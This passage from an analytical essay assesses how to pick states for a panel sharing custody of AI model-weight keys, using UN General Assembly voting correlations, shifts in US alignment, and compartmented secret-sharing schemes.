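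The Ukraine votes yield a correlation for only six of the 66 pairs of states, because both states' votes must vary. The five allies voted yes every time, while India, China and Russia never did. The six pairs include Brazil and the UAE, which voted identically on all eleven resolutions. Their yes votes completed the quorum on the four occasions when eight panel members voted yes.

### When the United States changed sides

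To learn whether states would follow a patron, a designer needs a case where the patron suddenly reversed its position. The United States did so in the Assembly on 24 February 2025, the third anniversary of the invasion. It voted against ES-11/7, a resolution from Ukraine and its supporters that mostly repeated earlier texts, and proposed a text of its own. It had voted for all eight previous resolutions on Wessel and Deen's list, but Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky had since fallen out publicly. In December the United States resumed voting with Ukraine.

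Two resolutions on human rights in the occupied territories, from December 2024 and December 2025, bracket the reversal. Eighty other states voted yes alongside the United States on the earlier one. In February, 64 of those 80 voted yes again and 16 did not:

- **Voted no:** Hungary, Israel, the Marshall Islands and Palau.
- **Abstained:** Argentina, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Grenada, Kiribati, Malawi, Micronesia, North Macedonia, Panama and Tuvalu.
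- **Were absent:** Ecuador and Georgia.

When the United States returned to voting yes in December 2025, 14 of the 16 did too, and the other two, Grenada and Kiribati, were absent. States that had lost sympathy for Ukraine would have had no reason to return to voting yes at the same time. In February, 29 other states had also moved in the opposite direction, voting yes after not supporting the human rights text.

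Comparing only the similar resolutions of February 2023 and February 2025 would greatly exaggerate the effect. Between those two votes, 47 states besides the United States stopped voting yes. But 32 of them, including Brazil and the UAE, had already withheld their support in December 2024, when the United States was still voting for Ukraine, so they can't have been following Washington.

Wessel and Deen classify 13 of the 16 as "US followers", leaving out Grenada, Kiribati and Tuvalu because of their other votes. They caution that these states' exact motives cannot be determined from the votes. Some may have followed the United States, while others may only have wanted to avoid choosing between it and Ukraine. Hungary's government at the time had its own disputes with Kyiv. The case for dependence is stronger for Palau, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia, since the United States is responsible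 for their defence. Palau's voting record is also the third most similar to that of the United States, and the Marshall Islands' is the sixth.

A share withheld out of caution blocks the key just as well as one withheld on instruction, so motive matters less for a custody panel than for a diplomat. About one supporter in five stopped consenting when the United States did. If a 12-member panel had consisted of the United States and eleven states drawn at random from the other 80, there is about a 15% chance that at least four of the eleven would have withdrawn with it, enough to block an 8-of-12 panel. But motive does affect whether the pattern would recur. A government that wanted to stay out of a quarrel might behave differently if its abstention decided the outcome.

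None of the five American allies on the example panel followed the American reversal, so Ukraine lost only one of the panel's votes. This supports treating the United States as separate from its allies, at least on this question, but it is only one event. If abstentions and absences are coded as refusals, Hungary's correlation with the United States over the eleven resolutions is 1, while Germany's is undefined because Germany's vote never changed. That difference comes entirely from votes cast on a single afternoon.

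### Votes on AI

Votes on AI and digital technology seem closer to a decision about model weights, but the panel has split on them in several different ways in a little over a year.

In August 2025 the Assembly agreed by consensus to create an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). That November, the Second Committee approved a text on information technology for development by 174 votes to 2, with Israel abstaining. Argentina and the United States voted no, so the other eleven members of the example panel all voted yes. By February 2026 the United States was objecting to the appointment of the scientific panel's 40 members. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the appointments because one of the experts was Russian, according to Star Tribune's *UN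 approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

Another alignment appeared in 2025, when the United States joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. American diplomats objected that the text could lead towards central, global control of a critical technology. A shared key would be a much stronger form of such control, so this vote may be the most informative one about Washington's attitude to joining a panel at all.

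In November 2026, Russia submitted a draft resolution on AI governance to the Second Committee. The draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussions of AI and called for technology transfer and more help for developing countries. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reports in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) that Russia had removed some disputed passages after other governments complained about parallel negotiations and too much emphasis on open-source technology. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57.

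Reports differ on the number of abstentions. РАПСИ gives 42, as does the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 and cites a UN press release. The higher figure fits the turnout in other votes better, since it implies that 183 states took part, the same number as in a vote on dust storms at around the same time and one fewer than in a vote on trade. However, EconoTimes also lists 47 abstentions for the trade vote and may have repeated the number by mistake, so only the official roll call can settle the count. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026.

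| AI or digital text | United States | UK, Canada, France, Germany, Japan | Russia | China, India, Brazil, South Africa, UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation of AI panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Information technology, November 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military AI, 2025 | No | Did not vote no | No | Did not vote no |
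| Russian draft on AI, November 2026 | Opposed | Opposed | Yes (sponsor) | Votes not reported |

"Opposed" in the last row is partly inferred. EconoTimes reports that Japan voted no and describes objections from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and the EU. If the six allies all voted no, the Russian draft would have failed on an 8-of-12 panel however the other five states voted. The 2025 text on information technology would have passed despite American objections.

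The allies gave different reasons for opposing the Russian draft. The United States thought it favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that it was an attempt to influence another UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada's objections were mostly procedural, and the British delegate pointed to the lack of consensus. A redraft that satisfied Canada and the EU might have left the United States alone in opposition, as it nearly was a year earlier.

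Who proposed the text probably mattered as well. A vote on a Russian draft partly reflects attitudes to Russia, just as Ukraine's vote on the scientific panel reflected its attitude to one Russian member. On a custody panel, the same request to run a model for vaccine research might get eleven consents if Brazil made it and six if Russia did, so a designer should estimate correlations separately for each likely requester.

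### Giving more weight to closer votes

Instead of choosing between all votes and AI votes, a designer can weight each vote by how closely it resembles a decision about a key. The weight could depend on the subject, on whether the text would grant or deny somebody something valuable, on whether it would have practical effects, and on who proposed it. If w is a resolution's weight and x is 1 for a yes and 0 for anything else, state i's weighted rate of consent is

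pᵢ = Σwxᵢ / Σw,

and the weighted correlation between two states is

ρᵢⱼ = (Σwxᵢxⱼ/Σw − pᵢpⱼ) / √[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)].

In the eight committee votes from November 2025, the correlation between the United States and Canada is 0.58 when all votes have equal weight. The votes on information technology and on economic coercion are arguably the most relevant, since one concerns access to technology and the other concerns withholding economic benefits. With invented weights of 1 for those two votes and 0.25 for the other six, the correlation falls to 0.41.

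Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Weighted votes are about as informative as (Σw)²/Σw² equally weighted votes, which is 5.2 for this example instead of 8. Over a full year, suppose 10 of 90 votes have a weight of 1 and the other 80 have a weight of 0.1. The 90 votes are then about as informative as 30 equally weighted ones. For a pair with a correlation near 0.3, the standard error rises from 0.10 to about 0.17, though using only the 10 closest votes would raise it to 0.30.

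A designer could also choose weights that make a favoured panel look independent. To prevent this, the designer should fix the weights before calculating any correlations, ideally with officials from several of the governments involved, and then repeat the calculation with a few other reasonable sets of weights. If a pair's correlation changes sign, as it might for the United States and Russia when military AI is given a large weight, the designer should report the range rather than an average.

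### Speeches and sponsorship

Governments also state their positions in the Assembly's general debate, where national leaders speak each year on subjects of their own choice. Baturo and colleagues collected these speeches so that researchers could estimate governments' preferences from the text. Speeches cover topics on which the Assembly rarely votes, and a government's choice of subject shows something about its priorities. But Wessel and Deen argue that governments base many decisions on Ukraine on practical interests and then justify them with a wider story. If so, two states that give similar speeches about sovereignty but depend on different suppliers might make different decisions about a key.

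The short statements that delegates make before or after a vote seem more useful because they explain why a state voted as it did. Zambia abstained on the Russian AI draft because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to take part in the next global dialogue. Mexico voted for it but asked the Assembly to respect the existing mandates of the scientific panel and the dialogue. A designer could code these reasons and give a pair of states a higher correlation when both refuse on the same grounds.

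A government commits itself a little more by sponsoring a text than by voting for it, because it has to put its name to the text before anyone knows the outcome. Sponsors are also a much smaller group. The Russian draft received 79 votes in favour but had only four co-sponsors, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, according to Коммерсантъ. All four had also voted with Russia against the last four Ukraine resolutions. Sponsorship is probably better evidence than the vote for identifying a patron's most committed partners. It is less helpful for the example panel, because many states never sponsor anything on a given subject and one state often sponsors on behalf of a group. For example, Iraq formally submitted the Group of 77's texts and Denmark the EU's, which doesn't show how strongly any individual member felt.

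### What would test the proxy directly

The best evidence would come from past cases in which several governments each controlled something another state wanted and had to decide whether to supply it. Examples include nuclear fuel, advanced machine tools, satellite launches and emergency loans. For each case, a researcher would record which states could have supplied the item, which refused, and whether a treaty or UN sanction left them any choice. The researcher would then calculate how strongly refusals were correlated for each pair of states, and compare that with the pair's voting record before each case.

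The collection would need requests that everyone approved as well as famous refusals. Otherwise it would repeat the problem with records of wars and sanctions, which leave out disputes that ended before anybody acted. It should also record who asked first and when each state answered. If the United States refuses and its allies refuse a month later, that suggests it influenced them, whereas if they all refuse on the same day, they may be relying on the same intelligence report.

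Such data would be hard to assemble. Governments keep most export licence refusals confidential. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, decides by consensus, so when one member objects, the others can stay silent. Several of the panel's members have had little to refuse, because few countries make reactor fuel or chipmaking machines. Even with forty usable cases for a pair of states, the margin of error on their correlation would be about 0.3, so the researcher would have to pool many pairs and estimate one general relationship between votes and refusals.

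Even a rough estimate of that relationship would be useful. Suppose pairs of states with a voting correlation of 0.4 had a refusal correlation of 0.2. Using 0.2 instead of 0.4 in the beta-binomial model would hardly change the example panel's risk of blocking. If the same relationship held for consenting to an improper release, though, the risk of collusion would fall by more than half. The researcher couldn't establish that from refusals alone, and would also need cases of states jointly supplying something, such as arms or nuclear technology, over others' objections.

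## Shifting alignments and the choice of key-holders

Voting records describe the past, but a panel might hold its key for decades. The American vote against ES-11/7 in February 2025 showed how quickly a government can change sides. A designer therefore has to ask how often key-holders change position, and whether the panel would still protect its members if one did.

### Who moved in 2025

Two opposite readings of the Assembly's recent votes appeared in February 2026. Focaldata's *Mapping the New Geopolitical Axis* (2026), a white paper from a research company, argued that the geopolitical centre of gravity was moving from the United States towards China, mainly because Europe had grown more distant from Washington. Semafor's *Global powers pivot toward China, report shows* (2026) reported this as a shift by the world's powers. Eleven days after the white paper, Erik Voeten replied in Good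 Authority that the United States had moved and nearly everyone else had not.

Focaldata uses a weighted correlation of votes to place each country on a scale from −1 (the United States) to +1 (China). It counts a country as aligned with one of the two if its score is more than 0.3 from zero. A problem with such a scale is that a country's score can change even when its own votes don't. Suppose the same ten resolutions come up every year, and France votes with the United States on seven of them and with China on five. The next year, the United States changes its vote on three of the seven, and no other country changes its votes. France now votes with the United States on four and with China on five, so it appears to have moved from the American side to the Chinese side.

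The agreement rate between two states falls by the same amount whichever of them has moved. It can also make enemies look like friends. According to AlterNet's *Trump’s 'America First' bluster sends allies into the arms of hos enemies*, the countries that shifted towards the United States include North Korea, Iran and South Africa. The United States probably joined them on some votes, as it joined North Korea on Ukraine, since it is hard to believe that all three governments warmed to Washington.

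Voeten instead looks at whether countries switch their votes on repeated resolutions. The United States switched on 12 in 2025, the most in any year, compared with four in 2018 and three in 2019. Many of these resolutions concerned nuclear arms control, development aid or human rights. The main American allies were among the 104 countries that switched on none, and most of the remaining countries switched on one or two. Besides the United States, only Argentina under President Javier Milei stood out.

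Voeten's reading seems the better supported of the two because it rests on repeated texts. But a count of switches leaves out votes on new resolutions, and two such votes in 2026 lowered the United States' agreement with other countries. In July, the United States and Israel alone opposed a declaration on urban development that 148 states supported, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026). One American objection was that the text discouraged unilateral economic measures. In September, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution to replace the Mercator world map with one that shows Africa's true size, as allAfrica (2026) reported.

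Other governments' positions have shifted too, at least on some subjects. Clingendael describes a gradual fall in support for Ukraine since the full-scale invasion. The Assembly has passed a resolution against the American embargo on Cuba in similar form almost every year since 1992. In October 2026, support for it was the lowest in 30 years, according to Euronews (2026).

If Canada and the United States agree less often, their ρ is lower regardless of which country moved, but who moved matters for predicting what happens next. On the example panel, 11 of the 66 pairs include the United States. If only the United States moved, the other 55 estimates are still good, and a single American election might restore the 11. If each ally had separately moved towards China, the designer would have to redo most of the table and could not expect one election to reverse the shift.

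### How often governments change their votes

Brazys and Panke, in *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, followed 154 contested resolutions that came up more than once between 1999 and 2010. States changed position on roughly 10% of these votes, but very unevenly. In a typical session the United States changed on five resolutions, and India and China on three each. The Republic of the Congo changed on almost 25, and Vanuatu and Tuvalu on more than 30. (These counts treat absence as a position and match resolutions by title, so they aren't comparable with Voeten's.)

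Poverty was the strongest predictor of vote changes. A country with an income of about $150 per person had an 18.5% chance of changing any given vote, nearly seven times the chance for the richest countries. Poor countries often have small missions in New York that receive no instructions on most subjects. One diplomat told the researchers that delegates sometimes "write their own instructions".

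States that depended on aid were also more likely to switch back and forth on the same resolution. China changed position 28 times over the whole period, and 25 of those were its first change on a given resolution. The Gambia changed position 361 times, and only 125 of those were first changes. Brazys and Panke think this pattern fits vote-buying, though it isn't direct evidence of it. For custody, a switch by China probably reflects a new policy, but a single switch by the Gambia is very weak evidence of one.

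The United States changes its votes less often than most small states, but how often it agrees with its allies varies a lot between presidents. *International Political Alignment during the Trump Presidency* (Mosler and Potrafke, 2020) found that Western countries agreed with the United States 7.2 percentage points less often in Trump's first term than under earlier presidents, or 4.4 points less often after adjusting for other factors, such as the mix of topics. The comparison goes back to 1949 and includes the 1960s, when agreement was above 85%, so more recent presidents make a fairer comparison. The other G7 members agreed with the United States 49.8% of the time under George W. Bush, 64.2% under Barack Obama and 56.8% under Trump up to August 2019.

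Agreement can fall because the United States moves, because its allies move, or because both do, so Mosler and Potrafke looked at how often each side supported resolutions on a given subject. American support for resolutions on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict fell from 16.7% before Trump to 2.9%, while other Western support rose slightly. On economic development, American support fell from 33.9% to 21.6%, while other Western support also rose. On nuclear proliferation, one of the subjects closest to key custody, the two sides moved together, with support falling by 11.5 points in the United States and 13.2 points among its allies. In 2025, however, the United States moved on nuclear arms control, among other subjects, and its main allies did not.

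An estimate can go out of date quickly. *China's influence at the United Nations* (Garcia-Herrero, Storella and Weil, November 2024) found that North America and the EU leaned towards the United States far more steadily than China's economic rise would suggest. Capital Economics' *The Shape of the Fractured World in 2026* reports that voting alignment between the United States and its allies then fell from a record high under Joe Biden to a record low in 2025. The consultancy sees no sign that the core alliances are breaking up, but it has moved India from "pro-US" to "unaligned" within about a year.

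### Testing a panel against several groupings

Suppose a designer chose the example panel in 2024, assuming that year's blocs would last. The table shows the panel's risks under five groupings. As in the earlier counts, all states in a bloc act together, and each bloc or single state has a one-in-five chance of refusing a proper request or of joining an improper release.

| Grouping | Chance of blocking | Chance of collusion |
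|---|---|---|
| Six allies plus India as one bloc, five single states | 20.0% | 13.4% |
| Six allies as one bloc, six single states | 20.1% | 6.9% |
| Five allies as one bloc, the United States and six others separate | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| Five allies as one bloc, six others as another, the United States apart | 36% | 4% |
| Everyone except the United States as one bloc | 20% | 20% |

If India and then the United States left the allied bloc, and nothing else changed, the risk of collusion would fall from 13.4% to 3.0%. The blocking risk would hardly change, because five allies could still block without other states. A designer worried about collusion would therefore have little reason to worry about the changes since 2024, unless the states outside the alliance had become more aligned with each other.

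The worst figures for blocking and collusion come from different groupings, so the designer should report each figure with the grouping that produces it. Averaging the rows would be a mistake, because nobody knows how likely each grouping is, and members need to know how bad blocking and collusion could get.

Deciding which groupings belong on the list is harder. Some evidence supports a bloc of everyone except the United States. Those eleven states all voted for the November 2025 text on information technology, which the United States opposed. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. American allies voted yes along with Russia and China, according to the Star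 Tribune. But appointing forty experts is very different from jointly releasing a model's weights. If one such vote were enough to put a bloc on the list, a designer would eventually have to include a bloc of all twelve, and the worst case for collusion would be at least 20% for every panel.

A reasonable standard is to treat states as a bloc only if they align in votes on several subjects, or in both votes and more consequential behaviour such as sanctions. The six allies easily meet this standard. Adding India to them does not, because the grouping rests on one consultancy's judgement and India agreed with the United States on only 40% of recorded votes in 2024. Without India, and without the bloc of eleven, the worst case for collusion is 6.9%. The 36% for blocking depends on China, Russia, India, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates acting together, which they did on development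 but not on Ukraine. A cautious designer might keep that grouping, but should say that the figure depends on it.

### Choosing a thirteenth state

Suppose the panel wants to add a member and raise its quorum from eight to nine, so that five refusals still block. If the six allies act as one and the other members decide separately, the result depends heavily on who joins:

| Panel | Effective number | Chance of blocking | Chance of collusion |
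|---|---|---|---|
| Original 8-of-12 | 3.4 | 20.1% | 6.9% |
| 9-of-13 with Australia as a seventh ally | 3.1 | 20.1% | 6.9% |
| 9-of-13 with a state outside every bloc | 3.9 | 20.4% | 3.0% |

If Australia always acts with the other allies, adding it changes neither risk. The allied bloc gains one share, but the quorum also rises by one, so the bloc still needs two other states to collude. The effective number falls from 144/42 to 169/55 because the bloc holds a larger part of the panel. If the quorum stayed at eight after Australia joined, the allies would need only one other state, and the risk of collusion would rise to 14.8%.

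Adding a state outside every bloc lowers the risk of collusion to 3.0%. Giving Canada's share to such a state and keeping the quorum at eight could achieve the same result without enlarging the panel, but would presumably be harder to negotiate.

Low correlations alone don't show that a state is independent. Erratic voting pulls a state's correlations towards zero, so a poor country that changes its vote thirty times a session may seem independent of everyone. Brazys and Panke's results suggest that some of these countries are unusually easy to pressure. A better candidate has low correlations with every bloc, seldom reverses its votes, and does not depend on another key-holder for aid, arms or energy.

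### When to re-estimate

An annual update makes sense, because the Assembly holds most of its votes between September and December. But a designer shouldn't react to every change. With 90 votes a year, the standard error of one pair's correlation is about 0.10, so the standard error of the difference between two years is about 0.14. A change smaller than about 0.3 could easily be chance.

Switches on repeated resolutions give an earlier warning, because the text stays the same. The designer could re-estimate whenever a large key-holder switches its vote on more than twice its usual number of resolutions, and after any change of government. The 12 American switches in 2025 would have easily met the first condition. The designer should also keep the old grouping on the list, because a bloc that has split may form again. In 2021, the Biden administration reversed five of the seven American switches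 from Trump's first term.

Acting on a new estimate is harder than making one. A panel can issue new shares with a higher quorum, but any eight states that kept their old shares could still rebuild the old key. The panel would have to re-encrypt the weights under a new key and destroy every copy encrypted under the old key. A state that stood to lose influence might refuse to take part. It is therefore safer to start with a rule that would still work if the blocs changed.

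### Requiring consent from several groups

Simmons, then at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, described such a rule in *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (1990). He imagined a treaty under which an action needs the approval of two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team. Extra Russian approvals can't make up for a missing American one. This is called compartmented secret sharing, which Chintamani, Paul and Sa (2025) define as requiring the participants to reach an overall threshold and each group to reach its own threshold.

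Ghodosi, Pieprzyk and Safavi-Naini, in *Secret sharing in multilevel and compartmented groups*, build the rule by using Shamir's method twice. In the earlier example, the line q(x) = 5 + 3x gave the shares 8 and 11, which together recover the key, 5. Here the 8 is a partial key for the panel's six allies, and the 11 is a partial key for the other six states. A second curve splits the 8 among the allies so that any four of them can rebuild it, and a third curve does the same with the 11 for the other six. Four allies and four other states can then recover both numbers, and from them the key. All six allies can recover only the 8, which is consistent with any value of the key.

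The panel might instead want group minimums that add up to less than the overall quorum, such as eight states in total, including at least three of the six allies, one of China and Russia, and two of India, Brazil, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A simple way is to write the key as the sum of two random numbers, protect one with the group minimums and the other with an ordinary 8-of-12 rule, and give each state a share of both. *Multipartite Secret Sharing by Bivariate Interpolation* (Tassa and Dyn) describes a scheme that needs only one share per state, using a polynomial in two variables and putting each group's shares on a separate line in the plane.

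Tassa and Dyn also work out which sets of states can block. If group i has nᵢ members and must supply at least tᵢ of them, then any nᵢ − tᵢ + 1 of its members can block, as can any n − m + 1 states from the whole panel. The table applies this to the example panel, again with the allies acting as one and the other six deciding separately.

| Rule | Who can block | Chance of blocking | Chance of collusion |
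|---|---|---|---|
| Any eight of twelve | Any five states | 20.1% | 6.9% |
| Eight, with minimums of three, one and two | Any five states, any four allies, China and Russia together, or three of the other four | 25.3% | 1.3% |
| Four allies and four others | Three from either half | 27.9% | 0.3% |

Under the rule in the bottom row, the allies need four of the other six states, instead of two, to collude with them. This cuts the risk of collusion to about a twentieth, but proper requests fail more often. If the other six states also act as a bloc, all three rules give the same 36% chance of blocking and 4% chance of collusion, because an ordinary 8-of-12 quorum already needs both blocs. Compartments therefore add protection only if the members of at least one group decide separately.

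Tassa and Dyn also describe rules that cap how many shares from each group count. If at most four allied shares count towards the eight, the allies again need four other states. A cap may suit a panel whose alignments are shifting, because the designer only has to identify the bloc that might dominate.

### Vetoes, gaming and labels

Requiring consent from every group gives each group a veto. Under the rule with three minimums, China and Russia could together block a request that the other ten states supported, whereas under the ordinary rule they would need three more states. One reply is that the allies can already block a request alone, so the rule only gives the other groups the same power. This answers a complaint about fairness, but it doesn't help a panel that is deadlocked.

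It would be better to reserve the stricter rule for releasing the weights, because a release can't be reversed. The panel could let an ordinary quorum run the model inside trusted hardware, but require consent from each group before anyone takes out an unencrypted copy. This only works if the hardware never leaks a copy, because otherwise an ordinary quorum would in effect be enough to release the weights too.

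Publishing the criteria would also invite governments to change their votes, as they already do when enough is at stake. In December 2017 the Assembly voted on the American decision to recognise Jerusalem as Israel's capital. Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that opposed the United States, and the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, warned delegations that the United States would be "taking names". The resolution passed by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions and 21 absences. In *Two Ways Trump May Attack the UN*, Coggins, Hong and Morse (2025) write that many countries changed their votes under this pressure.

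A government that wanted a share would have the opposite incentive, to vote against its friends so that it appeared independent. A patron might even tell its clients to do this to fill the panel with them. Suppose two states vote identically on 90 resolutions, each voting yes half the time. One of them would have to change about 23 votes to bring their correlation down to 0.5. If the designer gives ten closely related resolutions a weight of 1 and the other 80 a weight of 0.1, changing five of the ten is enough. Giving more weight to the most relevant votes makes the measure easier to game, although a government would also find those votes the hardest to change.

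The simplest protection is to choose the first panel using only votes cast before anyone announced the criteria. For later updates, the designer could publish the method but draw the resolutions at random after the session, so a government would have to change many votes to be sure of an effect. A burst of switches on repeated resolutions, without a new government or a crisis to explain it, would also be suspicious. Treaties and sanctions are harder to fake, since a state would have to give up a defence commitment or lose trade.

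Sorting states into blocs may offend the governments that the panel most needs. According to the State Department's *Report to the Congress on Voting Practices at the United Nations*, American law has long required a yearly assessment of each country's votes and its "responsiveness" to American policy. When Haley released the 2018 edition with a list of the ten countries that voted least often with the United States, the South African website Politicsweb ran the story under the title *Nikki Haley names and shames South Africa for UN voting* (2018). India would probably object just as strongly to a document that placed it in China's bloc.

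A designer could avoid such labels by using the estimates only to compare possible panels, without publishing a list of blocs. That doesn't work for a compartmented rule, which has to name its groups. The rule could use the UN's regional groups, which sound neutral, but requiring consent from every region would give Russia, Brazil and South Africa a veto each, because each is the panel's only member from its region. Groups that governments have chosen to join are more promising. The six allies on the example panel all belong to the G7, and the other six all belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. A rule requiring consent from four G7 members and four BRICS members would describe both halves in terms the governments use themselves, but it would still treat India and China as partners even though they are not partners on many questions.
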